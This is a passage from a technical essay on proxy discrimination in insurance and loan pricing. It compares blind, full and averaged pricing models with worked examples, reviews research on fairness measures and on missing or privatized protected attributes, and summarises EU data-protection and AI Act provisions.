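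Hansen and colleagues describe these subsidies precisely by dividing pricing into three steps. The insurer sorts customers into classes, averages the risk prices within each class, and then moves money between classes. In the example with costs of 100 and 200, sorting by x and averaging within each class gives the blind prices of 100 and 180. Multiplying the averaged prices by 1.12 gives 112 and 168, the same as starting from the blind prices, taking 12 from each customer with x = 0 and giving it to one with x = 1.

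This lets us ask how far prices must depart from risk to achieve a given result for each protected group. Hansen and colleagues prove that the required departure depends on how the groups are distributed across the classes. Two ways of sorting customers into classes can score equally well on a measure of how similar the classes are in group composition, yet require very different departures from risk.

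### Changing the probabilities instead of the prices

Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, propose a method that prevents subsidies between customers with different inputs. The insurer keeps its pricing rule and changes the probabilities that it feeds into the rule. For each set of inputs x, it looks for new probabilities that meet two conditions:

1. A small proportional change in the protected attribute has no effect on the price.
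2. The expected cost for customers with inputs x stays the same as in the real data.

If several sets of probabilities qualify, the insurer uses the one closest to the real probabilities, again measured by relative entropy.

Under the second condition, a price that is just the expected cost must equal the blind price, whatever the new probabilities are. In the health example, a 30-year-old smoker would pay €286, and the €56 for childbirth would remain in the smoking surcharge. The method protects the insurer from shortfalls and undercutting, but it does not remove the proxy effect. Miao and Pesenti leave indirect discrimination for future research.

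The method does change prices when the insurer adds a margin for bad outcomes. In the main example, the price is the expected cost plus 0.2 times the average cost in the worst 10% of cases. The expected cost stays fixed, but the new probabilities change the margin. For customers with very high risk, the price can end up above the full price for either sex. Averaging can't cause this, because an average always lies between the lowest and highest group prices.

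Miao and Pesenti tested the method on an invented car insurance portfolio with two protected attributes, sex and marital status. The price initially had an average sensitivity of 1.69 to sex and 1.39 to marital status. Removing the sensitivity to sex alone, with expected costs held fixed, raised the sensitivity to marital status to 1.65. Removing the sensitivity to marital status alone raised the sensitivity to sex to 1.89. Removing both at once was possible but required the largest change in the probabilities.

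With many protected attributes, there may be no set of probabilities that meets all the conditions. Miao and Pesenti then find a separate set for each attribute and combine them into a compromise that keeps expected costs unchanged. In the car insurance example, an equally weighted compromise left sensitivities of 0.89 to sex and 0.76 to marital status.

They also compare their prices with a price they call "discrimination-free", but the formula they give for it weights each group by P(d | x). These weights change with x, as in a blind model, so the comparison does not show how their method differs from averaging with fixed weights.

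The results also depend on how the insurer codes categories as numbers. Miao and Pesenti code women and men as −1 and +1 in one example, so the first condition requires the two sexes to have equal total weight in the price. If the insurer coded them as 0 and 1 in the same linear model, the condition would require men to have no weight, and the method would have no solution. Averaging avoids this problem because it uses the full price for each group and never treats the group's label as a quantity.

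## Insurance data with ethnicity: when the gap between groups grows

Averaging prices over ethnicity can leave a gap between what ethnic groups pay on average, because their other inputs differ. In some portfolios, it creates a gap where the full model had none.

### Two groups with equal costs

Suppose a car insurer has two groups of customers, A and B, of equal size. The input x is 1 for city residents and 0 for everyone else. A customer's expected claims are 100, plus 50 if they live in the city and minus 30 if they belong to group A. In group A, 80% of customers live in the city, compared with 20% in group B.

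| Customers | Share of portfolio | Full price | Blind price | Averaged price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, outside the city | 10% | 70 | 94 | 85 |
| Group A, city | 40% | 120 | 126 | 135 |
| Group B, outside the city | 40% | 100 | 94 | 85 |
| Group B, city | 10% | 150 | 126 | 135 |
| All group A | 50% | 110 | 119.6 | 125 |
| All group B | 50% | 110 | 100.4 | 95 |

City living adds 30 more to group A's average cost than to group B's, but group A costs 30 less at any given address, so the two groups have the same average cost. The full model captures both effects and charges each group 110 on average. The averaged model keeps the city surcharge of 50 but spreads group A's discount across all customers, so everyone in group A pays 15 more than their expected cost and everyone in group B pays 15 less.

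The blind model comes in between. City customers are more likely to belong to the cheaper group, so the model adds only 32 for living in the city. This negative proxy effect restores part of group A's discount, and averaging removes that part.

The same thing can happen whenever the full model adds the contribution of d to that of the other inputs. The three group gaps are then:

Averaged model: G

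Blind model: G + r · β₂

Full model: G + β₂

Here G is the gap that comes from the other inputs, and β₂ is the direct effect. The number r lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the other inputs reveal group membership. In the example, G is 30, β₂ is −30 and r is 0.36.

Replacing a blind model with an averaged one therefore widens the gap when the direct effect offsets the groups' difference in other inputs. The gap doesn't widen if the direct effect is so strong that it reverses the blind model's gap and makes it larger than G. Among the 100 invented defendants, race and criminal records both raised Black defendants' scores, so averaging narrowed the gap from 0.35 to 0.27.

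A city resident in group A pays no more than a neighbor in group B. But group A as a whole can object that it pays 14% more than its claims cost, while group B pays 14% less.

### Why equal group prices are a different aim

Lindholm and colleagues (2024) argue that proxy discrimination concerns how an insurer calculates prices, whereas equality between groups concerns the resulting prices. In their simplest example, a customer's expected cost equals the customer's age, regardless of sex. The full, blind and averaged prices are then identical, with no direct or proxy effect. But the men are 45 on average and the women 35, so men pay 10 more on average.

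The health insurance example has offsetting effects, like the city example. The men are again 10 years older on average and costs rise with age, but women cost 10 more than men of the same age, and another 20 more between the ages of 20 and 40. On average, women's full prices are about 12.5 higher than men's, their blind prices 3 lower and their averaged prices 7 lower. If the age difference is large enough, the averaged price has the largest gap of the three.

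Prices can also discriminate without a gap between groups. The earlier blind price of x₁ − x₂ had no group gap but relied on proxies. Lindholm and colleagues construct another price that passes all three standard group fairness tests but uses the protected attribute, d, directly. In their example, the input x is the sum of d and an unrelated quantity, and only the unrelated quantity helps to predict claims. The full price isolates that quantity by subtracting d from x. The resulting price is unrelated to d, but the insurer needs each customer's d to calculate it.

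The same difficulty arises in the city example, where any price that depends only on x produces a group gap of 0.6 times the surcharge for living in the city. Of these prices, only a flat price of 110 removes the gap and still covers the total cost. An insurer that wants both a city surcharge and equal average prices for the two groups has to charge them differently for the same address.

Methods that equalize prices often use optimal transport, a technique for turning one distribution into another with as little change as possible. Lindholm and colleagues apply it to age in the health insurance example, adding 5 years to every woman's age and subtracting 5 from every man's. Both sexes then have the same distribution of adjusted ages, and a model fitted to those ages gives them the same distribution of prices. But a woman and a man who are both 40 have adjusted ages of 45 and 35, so they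 can pay different prices because of their sex.

The paper calls this situation paradoxical. The insurer appears to have removed proxy discrimination, but only by introducing direct discrimination, and the ban on proxies presupposes that direct discrimination is forbidden. An adjustment would be easier to defend if the adjusted input had its own meaning. For example, the same waist-to-hip ratio indicates different health risks in men and women, so there could be a medical reason to adjust it by sex. Optimal transport, however, only makes the distributions match, regardless of the medical facts.

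Its effect on accuracy also depends on chance. In the health insurance example, adjusting ages reduced the average squared error from 197 for the blind price to 163. The error fell because women cost more than men of the same age, and the method happened to raise women's prices by adding years to their ages. When the researchers made women the older group, the method subtracted years from women's ages and the error rose to 291.

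Insurers can apply optimal transport to the finished prices instead of the inputs, but the adjustments can be hard to explain. In the example, women aged 30 and women aged 50 both have a full price of 50, so they receive the same discount, even though the younger women's costs are high because of pregnancy and the older women's because of age. Each insurer would also need its own adjustment, because the relationship between sex and age differs between customer bases.

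### Distance from the nearest admissible price

In their 2026 study, Lindholm and colleagues propose a measure of proxy discrimination that an auditor can apply to any set of prices without knowing how the insurer produced them. The auditor needs an estimate of the full model, f(x, d), and compares the insurer's prices with a set of admissible ones:

c + Σ v(d) · f(x, d), summed over all values of d

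The constant c and the weights v(d) must be the same for every customer. The weights cannot be negative, and their sum cannot exceed 1. This set includes every averaged price, every flat price and every mixture of the two. The measure for a price π(x) is:

PD = (average squared distance from π(x) to the nearest admissible price) / (variance of π(x))

PD ranges from 0 to 1, and an admissible price has a PD of 0. In the earlier example, where the blind price is ½ + 2x and the averaged price is 1 + x, the blind price has a PD of 0.25. A price of 3x, which puts even more weight on x and predicts claims less well, has a PD of 0.44.

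The study's second measure of group differences is the share of the variance in prices that lies between groups rather than within them. Like PD, it does not change if the insurer multiplies all its prices by the same factor.

Neither measure would reveal the problem with averaging in the city example. The blind price of 94 + 32x has a PD of zero, because it equals 0.64 times an averaged price plus a constant. The proxy effect has cut the city surcharge from 50 to 32, but PD is the same as it would be for a harmless mixture with a flat price. Lindholm and colleagues mention a stricter version for blind prices, which sets c to zero, makes the weights add up to 1, and gives 0.32 here. The between-group share of variance is 36% for both the blind and averaged prices, even though averaging widens the gap in money from 19 to 30, because it spreads out all the prices in the same proportion.

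Because the weights in the nearest admissible price generally depend on how x and d occur together among the insurer's customers, the study does not propose that insurers charge that price.

### Ethnicity in a motor insurance portfolio

A multinational insurer gave Lindholm and colleagues motor insurance data from around the turn of the century, with 41,608 claims over 165,511 years of cover. The insurer had recorded customers' ethnicity to monitor who was buying insurance, but did not use it to set prices. To protect confidentiality, the researchers replaced the names of the five ethnic groups with random numbers. Group 1 averaged 0.36 claims per year of cover, and the other groups averaged 0.23 to 0.26.

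The researchers used neural networks to predict claims, so the prices below are expected claims per year rather than amounts of money.

| Price | Share of price variance between ethnic groups | Proxy discrimination (PD) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 8.9% | 0.92% |
| Blind | 6.4% | 0.28% |
| Averaged | 5.3% | 0% |

In these data, averaging reduced the between-group share of variance. The group differences in expected claims must also have shrunk, unless the averaged prices had at least 20% more variance than the blind ones. This suggests that ethnicity and the other inputs mostly moved prices in the same direction. The study warns that the result may not hold in other data.

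PD is a ratio of squared quantities, so a PD of 0.28% means that blind prices typically differed from the nearest admissible price by about 5% of their standard deviation. Lindholm and colleagues judged the PD substantial after comparing it with the effect of deliberate distortions to the model.

The effect was also concentrated in group 1, especially among young drivers. To find out which inputs were responsible, the researchers took the difference between each customer's blind price and the nearest admissible price, and estimated how much of the variation in that difference each input explained. Age explained a moderate amount, and an input labelled "covariate 17" explained the most. The researchers withheld its real name for commercial reasons.

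One category of this input contains 17% of group 1 but less than 2% of every other group. Roughly two thirds of the drivers in that category belong to group 1, although the group makes up less than 9% of the portfolio. A blind model can therefore charge these drivers partly for their likely ethnicity. For some members of group 1, the blind price was about 0.06 claims per year too high, almost a quarter of the portfolio's average of 0.25.

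Two other inputs reduced proxy discrimination as measured by one of the study's methods. They may have captured part of the reason claims differed between ethnic groups, so that the remaining inputs served less as proxies for ethnicity. An insurer that deleted every input correlated with ethnicity could lose this benefit.

Averaging did much less to reduce the differences between groups. Among drivers aged about 20, ethnicity accounted for around 30% of the variance in both blind and averaged prices.

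### Separating an input's own effect from its proxy effect

Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, measure the proxy effect of each input in a way that can also detect negative effects. They define a function that takes two sets of inputs:

ν(x, x′) = Σ f(x, d) · P(d | x′), summed over all values of d

The first set, x, determines what a customer would cost in each group. The second set, x′, determines how much weight each group gets. If x and x′ are the same, the result is the blind price. Changing an input only in x gives that input's own effect on the price, and changing it only in x′ gives its proxy effect.

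In the city example, the own effect of moving into the city is +50 and the proxy effect is −18, which add up to the blind model's surcharge of 32. The method therefore reveals the negative proxy effect that PD scores as zero. It uses derivatives for inputs such as age. For categories, Abootalebi and colleagues first convert the inputs into numerical coordinates, then add up the small changes along a straight line from one customer profile to another.

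They tested this on 172,559 European policyholders, with sex as the protected attribute. Women were expected to make 7.7% more claims than men with the same inputs. But the overall rates were almost equal, at 0.0535 claims per year for women and 0.0528 for men, so women's other inputs must have predicted fewer claims. For example, one category of the most influential input was associated with fewer claims and a higher chance of being a woman. A blind model would give people in that category too small a discount.

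These real data show the same offsetting pattern as the city example. The published figures imply that women's full prices would be about 1% higher than men's on average, and their averaged prices about 6% lower. But the blind model would already show most of that 6% gap, because the other inputs revealed little about sex. When the researchers changed one input at a time, the input's own effect typically moved the price by 9.6% of the average premium, and its proxy effect by only 0.24%.

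Proxy effects were also small in a second data set, from a public insurance pricing competition. When the researchers reassigned customers' sex at random so that it depended about ten times more strongly on age, the proxy effects of age became about ten times larger, although the own effects still dominated. Abootalebi and colleagues conclude that costly changes to pricing would be unnecessary for the two original portfolios. They warn against generalizing this to other attributes, and cite the motor data on ethnicity as a case with strong proxy effects.

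### The case for solidarity between groups

People who care most about the group gap may not accept averaging as a solution, even if it removes every proxy effect. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2025), in *A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates*, describe solidarity as the foundation of insurance. Early insurers put all their customers in one pool, and later ones used data to divide customers into smaller and smaller pools. An insurer that could predict every claim perfectly might charge each customer the exact cost of their own claims, and nobody would share any risk.

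Solidarity between protected groups means deliberately giving them similar prices even when their risks differ. Those differences may themselves result from history and economic disadvantage. As insurers collect more detailed data, they find more statistical justification for charging disadvantaged groups more.

Côté and colleagues treat solidarity as one of three competing goals, alongside matching prices to expected costs and removing proxy effects. They arrange five kinds of premium on a spectrum from matching costs to solidarity. The averaged price, which they call the "aware" premium, is in the middle.

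They estimated all five with data on about 768,000 vehicles insured in Québec in 2016 and 2017, where claims for damage in at-fault accidents averaged about $190 a year. The protected attribute was a low credit score, which they used as a sign of economic hardship. They chose it partly because of the argument that pricing by credit score harms low-income and ethnic minority customers most.

The table shows two distances between customers with low and high credit scores. The first compares the groups' premiums. The second compares how far those premiums differ from the averaged price, which is the study's measure of proxy effects.

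| Premium | How the insurer calculates it | Distance between groups' premiums | Distance due to departures from the averaged price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | Full model | $117 | $67 |
| Unaware | Blind model | $63 | $13 |
| Aware | Averaged model | $50 | $0 |
| Hyperaware | Average corrective premium among people with the same x | $50 | $10 |
| Corrective | Full prices, adjusted by optimal transport to give both groups the same distribution | $1 | $50 |

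Averaging brought the groups closer together than the blind model did. Customers with low credit scores had higher expected claims than others with the same inputs, and their other inputs also tended to predict more claims, so the two effects did not offset each other.

The hyperaware premium is designed to equalize prices between groups without using the customer's own credit score, but it left the gap at least as large as averaging did. Only the corrective premium made the groups' prices nearly equal, and it does this by charging customers with the same driving record different prices because of their credit scores. This supports the objection that Lindholm and colleagues raise against methods that equalize prices.

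Moving away from the cost-matching end of the spectrum can widen the gap between groups. In the city example, the full price is at that end and has no gap in average prices, while the averaged price has a gap of 30.

Côté and colleagues also looked for the customers whom proxy effects harm most. Most customers would pay slightly less under the blind model than under the averaged one, but a minority could pay 15–30% more. The worst affected were drivers with less than three years' experience and no property insurance, 82% of whom had low credit scores. Their average premium was $536 under the blind model and $468 under the averaged model.

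These drivers' actual claims averaged $540, so the blind price was almost exactly right for them as a group, although the study calls the difference between it and the averaged price an overcharge. Under the averaged price, other customers would pay part of these drivers' costs. The 18% who had good credit have the strongest complaint, because their full price would be roughly $400.

A corrective premium would go further and charge this segment $427 on average. Across the portfolio, it would give large discounts to customers with low credit scores and add small surcharges for the rest. Côté and colleagues suggest that a public scheme could fund the discounts instead, so that everyone else pays a price based on their own risk. This would answer the complaint about cross-subsidies between customers. But the insurer would still have to know each customer's group and use it to set the price,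 which many people would find harder to accept for ethnicity than for credit scores.

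## Insurers that do not know the protected attribute

An insurer that charges averaged prices never has to ask a new customer's ethnicity, but it needs past customers' ethnicity to train the full model. The insurer in the motor study had recorded it, which is unusual. Elzayn, Black and colleagues point out in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* that companies and government agencies rarely hold data on race for everyone they deal with, even when they are under pressure to measure racial bias.

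To stop a model from inferring a protected attribute, an insurer first has to collect it, which Lindholm and colleagues call an apparent paradox. An insurer that knows the attribute for a tenth of its customers could train the full model on those customers alone, but that would waste everyone else's claims records.

### Learning from the customers who answer

In 2022, Lindholm and colleagues proposed a multi-task network that learns from all customers. It consists of two neural networks, neither of which takes the protected attribute as an input. One uses a customer's other inputs x to estimate a price for each group, f(x, d). The other uses them to estimate the probability that the customer belongs to each group, P(d | x). The blind price is the average of the group prices, weighted by these probabilities.

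Training adjusts both networks to minimize the sum of three errors:

1. For customers whose group is known, the error of the price for their own group.
2. For the same customers, the error of the predicted group probabilities.
3. For all customers, the error of the blind price.

The third part is how customers whose group is unknown contribute. In the earlier health insurance example, 30-year-old smokers cost €286 on average, and 80% of them are women. If the women cost €315 on average, judging by the customers who gave their sex, the men must cost (286 − 0.8 × 315) / 0.2 = €170. The insurer can calculate this even if few men gave their sex, but the calculation magnifies errors, so overestimating the women's cost by €5 would lower the estimate for men by €20.

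After training, the insurer averages the group prices with fixed weights, as usual. It no longer needs the group probabilities to price a customer, but averaging them over all customers gives an estimate of each group's population share.

Lindholm and colleagues tested the network on 100,000 simulated customers much like those in the health insurance example. When everyone's sex was known, an ordinary network that took sex as an input was slightly more accurate. They then deleted sex at random for 10% to 90% of customers and trained the ordinary network on those whose sex was still known. The multi-task network produced better averaged prices when sex was known for fewer than half the customers, and its accuracy declined only mildly as that share fell further.

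In a harder test, sex was deleted more often from the records of smokers aged 45 or under, about 80% of whom were women. The table gives each network's error as its relative entropy from the true averaged price, multiplied by 1,000. A perfect model would score zero.

| Sex missing, smokers up to 45 | Sex missing, everyone else | Women among customers of known sex | Women, multi-task estimate | Error, ordinary network | Error, multi-task network |
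|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 45.1% | 45.1% | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 70% | 70% | 44.3% | 44.3% | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 70% | 42.4% | 45.0% | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 70% | 40.3% | 44.9% | 0.93 | 0.38 |

These errors are all small compared with the accuracy any insurer loses by not pricing by sex. On the same scale, even the exact averaged price differs from the full price by 7.9.

The test conditions were still favorable, because whether sex was missing depended only on age and smoking, which the insurer records. Lindholm and colleagues suggest that insurers could offer discounts to customers who disclose protected attributes, but warn that the people who accept may not be typical. If women who expected high medical bills tended to refuse, data from the women who accepted would understate women's costs, and age and smoking might not explain the difference between the two groups. The network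 also cannot make up for a lack of data on groups that are rare in the portfolio itself, such as elderly women who smoke.

### How wrong records bring the proxy effect back

Records of the protected attribute can also be wrong. Suppose that at a given x, half the customers are in group A and cost 100, and half are in group B and cost 130. If a random 20% of records show the wrong group, customers recorded as A cost 106 on average and those recorded as B cost 124. The estimated direct effect is then 18 instead of 30.

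The averaged price at this x is still correct, since the mean of 106 and 124 is 115. The trouble starts when the group mix changes with x. In the earlier city example, group A made up 80% of city customers and 20% of the others. City living added 50 to a customer's cost, and belonging to group A subtracted 30. Here is what the insurer would estimate if 20% of its records were wrong:

| Customers | Price, group A | Price, group B | Averaged price |
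|---|---|---|---|
| City, correct records | 120 | 150 | 135 |
| City, 20% wrong | 121.8 | 135 | 128.4 |
| Outside the city, correct records | 70 | 100 | 85 |
| Outside the city, 20% wrong | 85 | 98.2 | 91.6 |

The averaged surcharge for living in the city falls from 50 to 36.8, compared with 32 in the blind model. Averaging has removed only about a quarter of the proxy effect, even though four out of five records are correct. In the city, a customer recorded as B is as likely to belong to group A as to group B. Because the record is so unreliable, the model also uses the address as evidence of the customer's group.

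### Answers altered on purpose

Sometimes the errors are deliberate, because they protect privacy. In randomized response, a survey technique from 1965, a random process changes some of the answers, so that no single answer proves anything about the person who gave it. The formal standard, ε-local differential privacy, requires that no answer be more than e^ε times as likely to come from one group as from another. With K groups, this means keeping the true answer with probability

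π = e^ε / (K − 1 + e^ε)

and otherwise replacing it with one of the other groups at random. With two groups and π = 0.8, an answer of "A" is four times as likely from a member of group A as from a member of group B.

*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* shows how to train the full model on such answers. In its main arrangement, a trusted third party holds the altered answers. The insurer sends the third party the customers' claims and other inputs, and the third party fits a separate price function for each group and returns the prices.

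The correction works by counting every customer in the fit for every group, with different weights. With two groups, the weight is π / (2π − 1) for the group on record and −(1 − π) / (2π − 1) for the other one. At π = 0.8 these are 4/3 and −1/3. The negative weights cancel out, on average, the customers recorded in the wrong group. For the customers whose recorded groups cost 106 and 124:

Group A: 4/3 × 106 − 1/3 × 124 = 100

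Group B: 4/3 × 124 − 1/3 × 106 = 130

In the city example, the same correction recovers both the surcharge of 50 and the mixing weights. If 10% of customers belonged to a minority, 26% of the altered answers would name that group, and the correction would give 4/3 × 26% − 1/3 × 74% = 10%.

With unlimited data, minimizing the corrected error gives the same model as training on the true answers. For n customers, the paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

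loss ≤ best possible loss + 4R + 2MW · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

R measures how flexible the model is, M is the largest loss one customer can cause, and W is the factor by which the false answers used to protect privacy increase the last term. With two groups, W equals 1 / (2π − 1), which is 1.25 when 90% of answers are true, 1.67 at 80% and 2.5 at 70%. To keep the last term as small as it would be if all answers were true, the insurer would need about 1.6, 2.8 or 6.3 times as many customers, respectively.

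The negative weights can cause problems in a very flexible model. If only one customer has a certain combination of inputs and is recorded as group A, training can reduce the corrected error by moving group B's price for those inputs as far as possible from that customer's claims. The guarantee assumes that the loss has an upper limit, which rules out extreme cases. The paper's tests used linear models and small networks.

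In a simulation with 5,000 customers, the group prices got slightly worse when the share of true answers fell from 90% to 80%, and much worse at 70%. Tests on the health costs of 1,338 Americans also showed larger errors with more noise. The damage was smaller when a neural network first converted the inputs into features that predicted costs well.

All of this assumes that someone knows π, but nobody does if the errors come from customers misreporting their group. The paper's solution is to look for inputs that reveal the group with certainty. If everyone with those inputs belongs to group A, the share of them recorded as A equals π. In practice, the third party fits a model to the recorded groups and uses the highest probability it predicts as its estimate of π.

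If no inputs are that revealing, the estimate of π will tend to be too low. In the city example, the best evidence of belonging to group A is living in the city, and 68% of city customers would be recorded as A when π is 0.8. An insurer that took π to be 0.68 would correct too much, turning the recorded difference of 18 into a direct effect of 18 / (2 × 0.68 − 1) = 50, when the true effect is 30.

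Underestimating π does more harm than overestimating it. Here an estimate of 0.7 would give a direct effect of 45, and 0.9 would give 22.5. The paper's experiments showed the same asymmetry, and its estimates of π on the health cost data were too low at all three noise levels. The paper suggests erring on the high side, which makes the prices more stable but leaves some of the proxy effect in them.

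### Guessing the group from names and addresses

American companies and agencies often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. This method uses the racial mix of people with a person's surname and the racial mix of their neighborhood to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. In a 2022 settlement with the US housing department, Meta agreed to build a system that uses a version of this method to measure racial differences in who sees its advertisements.

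The errors in these guesses are not random, so the correction for randomized response does not apply. Suppose the insurer in the city example guesses from location alone and gives every city customer an 80% chance of belonging to group A. City customers cost 32 more than others, but the guess adds no information beyond location, so the insurer cannot tell how much of that difference comes from location and how much from the group. If the insurer turned the guesses into labels, everyone in the city would be in group A and everyone else in group B. The groups would not overlap in location, so the averaged price would depend entirely on extrapolation, as it did for some of the restaurants.

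A surname can add information if the pricing model does not use it. But the estimated direct effect is then reliable only if surnames are related to claims solely through group membership. This may not hold if members of a group who have distinctive surnames differ from other members in income or where they grew up.

Elzayn and colleagues worked out the direction of the error when an analyst measures the gap between two groups using estimated probabilities of group membership. One method counts each person partly in each group, according to those probabilities. Another fits a straight line relating the outcome to the probability. The true gap lies between the two estimates if two correlations have the same sign: the one between outcome and actual group among people with the same probability, and the one between outcome and probability among people in the same group.

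The city example fails this condition. At a given location, group A costs less than group B, but within each group, people with a higher guessed chance of being in A cost more because they live in the city. The two methods would give estimates that group A costs 19 or 53 more than group B, although the groups cost the same.

Checking the condition requires knowing the true group of at least some people. Researchers studying American tax audits got this information by matching taxpayers to voter registration records, and Meta worked with the polling company YouGov to ask users directly. With such a sample, Elzayn and colleagues set limits on the true gap that were up to 5.5 times tighter than those of earlier methods. An insurer with a similar sample could also train the multi-task network on it without having to guess from surnames.

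### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so the rule mainly affects insurers that want to average over ethnicity. One exception is the customer's explicit consent, which the European Parliament's research service gives as an example (EPRS, 2025). But consent must be freely given, so a large discount for disclosing ethnicity might not withstand a legal challenge.

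The AI Act of 2024 added a narrow exception to the GDPR for correcting bias. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* describes the dispute over it. Organizations struggle to find and correct discrimination without an exception, but using one means storing sensitive data that they could leak or misuse, and that may not be enough to make a system fair.

Originally, only providers of high-risk AI systems could use the exception. That category includes systems for pricing life and health insurance but not car insurance. The European Commission proposed extending the exception in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) did so in July 2026. A new Article 4a also covers providers of other AI systems and organizations that use AI systems, so a car insurer can now rely on it. The article does not require these providers and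 organizations to look for bias.

The Commission proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council and the Parliament raised this to "strictly necessary". CADE's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate* reports that the EU's data protection authorities had wanted to limit the extension to cases where bias could cause demonstrably serious harm. For the newly covered organizations, the final text requires that the bias be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

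Several of the other conditions affect how an insurer could carry out averaging:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- The insurer uses state-of-the-art security and privacy protection.
- No other party receives the sensitive data or has access to it.
- The insurer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.

Averaging is fairly compatible with deleting the data, because the trained model does not need a new customer's group. But an insurer that retrains its model every year may have to ask its customers for their group again. The ban on access by other parties is harder to reconcile with outside help, since an insurer that collected ethnicity and sent it to a vendor for training would appear to break it. A third party that collected altered answers itself and returned only prices would have a stronger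 argument that the ban was respected, although an altered answer linked to a named customer is probably still personal data.

Article 4a already applies, but the main duties for high-risk systems such as health insurance pricing start on 2 December 2027. The EU is also negotiating changes to the GDPR. One proposal would create an exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets. *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (ztfr.eu) distinguishes this from the deliberate use that Article 4a permits. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Two weeks earlier, the groups in the European Parliament were still far from agreement, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten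 entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

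## Loans and reoffending: learning from discriminatory decisions

Insurance claims are a sensible target for a model to predict because they are costs the insurer actually paid. A bank that trains a model on its loan officers' past decisions has a harder problem, because the officers may have discriminated. If they did, their decisions are discriminatory labels, and a model that predicts them well will repeat the discrimination. Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2021), in *Resilience of Supervised Learning Algorithms to Discriminatory Data Perturbations*, asked whether averaging can recover the decisions that fair officers would have made. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, connected the same idea to discrimination law and to measures of how much each input influences a model.

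### Induced discrimination

Both papers use the example of a loan's interest rate. A fair officer starts from a base rate β₀ and charges less to people with higher salaries, x₁. A discriminating officer also adds an amount for race:

Fair rate: u = β₀ − x₁

Recorded rate: y = β₀ − x₁ + d

Suppose d is +1 for Black applicants and −1 for white applicants, so Black applicants pay 2 percentage points more. The groups are the same size. The bank also records the applicant's zip code, x₂, which has nothing to do with the fair rate. x₂ is +1 in areas where 80% of applicants are Black and −1 in areas where 80% are white. Salary is unrelated to race or zip code.

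The full model learns the recorded rule exactly. The blind model learns β₀ − x₁ + 0.6x₂, where 0.6 is the correlation between zip code and race. The averaged model learns β₀ − x₁, which is the fair rule. With a base rate of 7%, applicants with an average salary would get these rates:

| Applicant | Fair rate | Full model | Blind model | Averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, mostly Black area | 7% | 8% | 7.6% | 7% |
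| Black, mostly white area | 7% | 8% | 6.4% | 7% |
| White, mostly Black area | 7% | 6% | 7.6% | 7% |
| White, mostly white area | 7% | 6% | 6.4% | 7% |

The officers ignored zip codes, but the blind model charges 1.2 points more in mostly Black areas. This resembles redlining, in which American banks denied loans to whole neighborhoods because of who lived there.

Grabowicz and colleagues call this induced discrimination, which occurs when a model changes the influence of an input associated with the protected attribute. They measure influence by the controlled direct effect, the change in the decision when one input changes and everything else, including d, stays the same. For zip code, this effect is 0 in the officers' decisions and 1.2 points in the blind model. The proxy effect from the omitted-variable formula is one cause, but a model can also induce discrimination by giving a relevant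 input too little weight.

Grabowicz (2022), in *Fair and explainable machine learning under current legal frameworks*, gives a hiring example similar to the earlier one of diabetes and native language. An applicant's type of degree may be relevant to the job even if it is associated with race, while whether the college was public or private hardly matters. Averaging keeps the influence of the degree and gives the type of college no weight, whereas a method that forces equal hiring rates removes the influence of both. Grabowicz considers induced discrimination "as illegal as redlining", but that is easier to argue when zip codes are used deliberately than when they are used accidentally.

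### Population weights and fitted weights

In their 2022 paper, Grabowicz and colleagues call the averaged model with population shares as weights the "marginal interventional mixture". They prove that it preserves the influence of the other inputs, x, in the sense that when x changes, the averaged prediction changes by exactly as much as the full model's prediction does on average across the population's mix of groups. They also prove a similar result for SHAP, a popular way of dividing a prediction among the inputs. For a broad class of smooth models, population shares preserve the combined SHAP influence of the other inputs at least as well as any other fixed weights.

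The earlier paper proposes the "optimal interventional mixture", which fits the weights to the data:

1. Train the full model with d included.
2. Keep that model fixed, and find the weights on the values of d that make the averaged predictions as close as possible to the recorded decisions. No weight can be negative, and they must add up to 1.
3. Score new people with those weights.

For the usual error measures, standard software can reliably find the best weights in step 2. If the full model adds the contribution of d to that of x, and the developer minimizes squared error, the fitted weights give the same predictions as population shares would.

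In other models, fitted weights can bring the proxy effect back. In the earlier insurance example with costs of 100 and 200, putting 80% of the weight on d = 1 minimizes squared error and reproduces the blind prices. Such weights are "optimal" only for predicting the recorded decisions, which is a questionable goal if those decisions were discriminatory.

### When averaging recovers the fair rule

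Grabowicz and colleagues prove that averaging recovers the fair rule up to a constant if discrimination adds a fixed amount for each group:

Fair decision: u = f(x) + ν

Recorded decision: y = f(x) + h(d) + ν

Here h(d) is the amount that discrimination adds for group d, and ν is random noise unrelated to x or d. As the amount of data grows, the optimal mixture approaches

a(x) = f(x) + C

The proof assumes that the full model can represent the true pattern and that the fitting method finds it given enough data. It also assumes that the developer uses the same error measure throughout, either squared or absolute. With squared error, C is the average of h(d) over the population.

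In the loan example, C is zero because the officers overcharged Black applicants by as much as they undercharged white ones. Suppose instead that 30% of applicants were Black, and that the officers overcharged them by 2 points but charged white applicants fairly. The averaged model would then charge everyone 0.6 points too much, as the court clerks' false entries raised every defendant's score.

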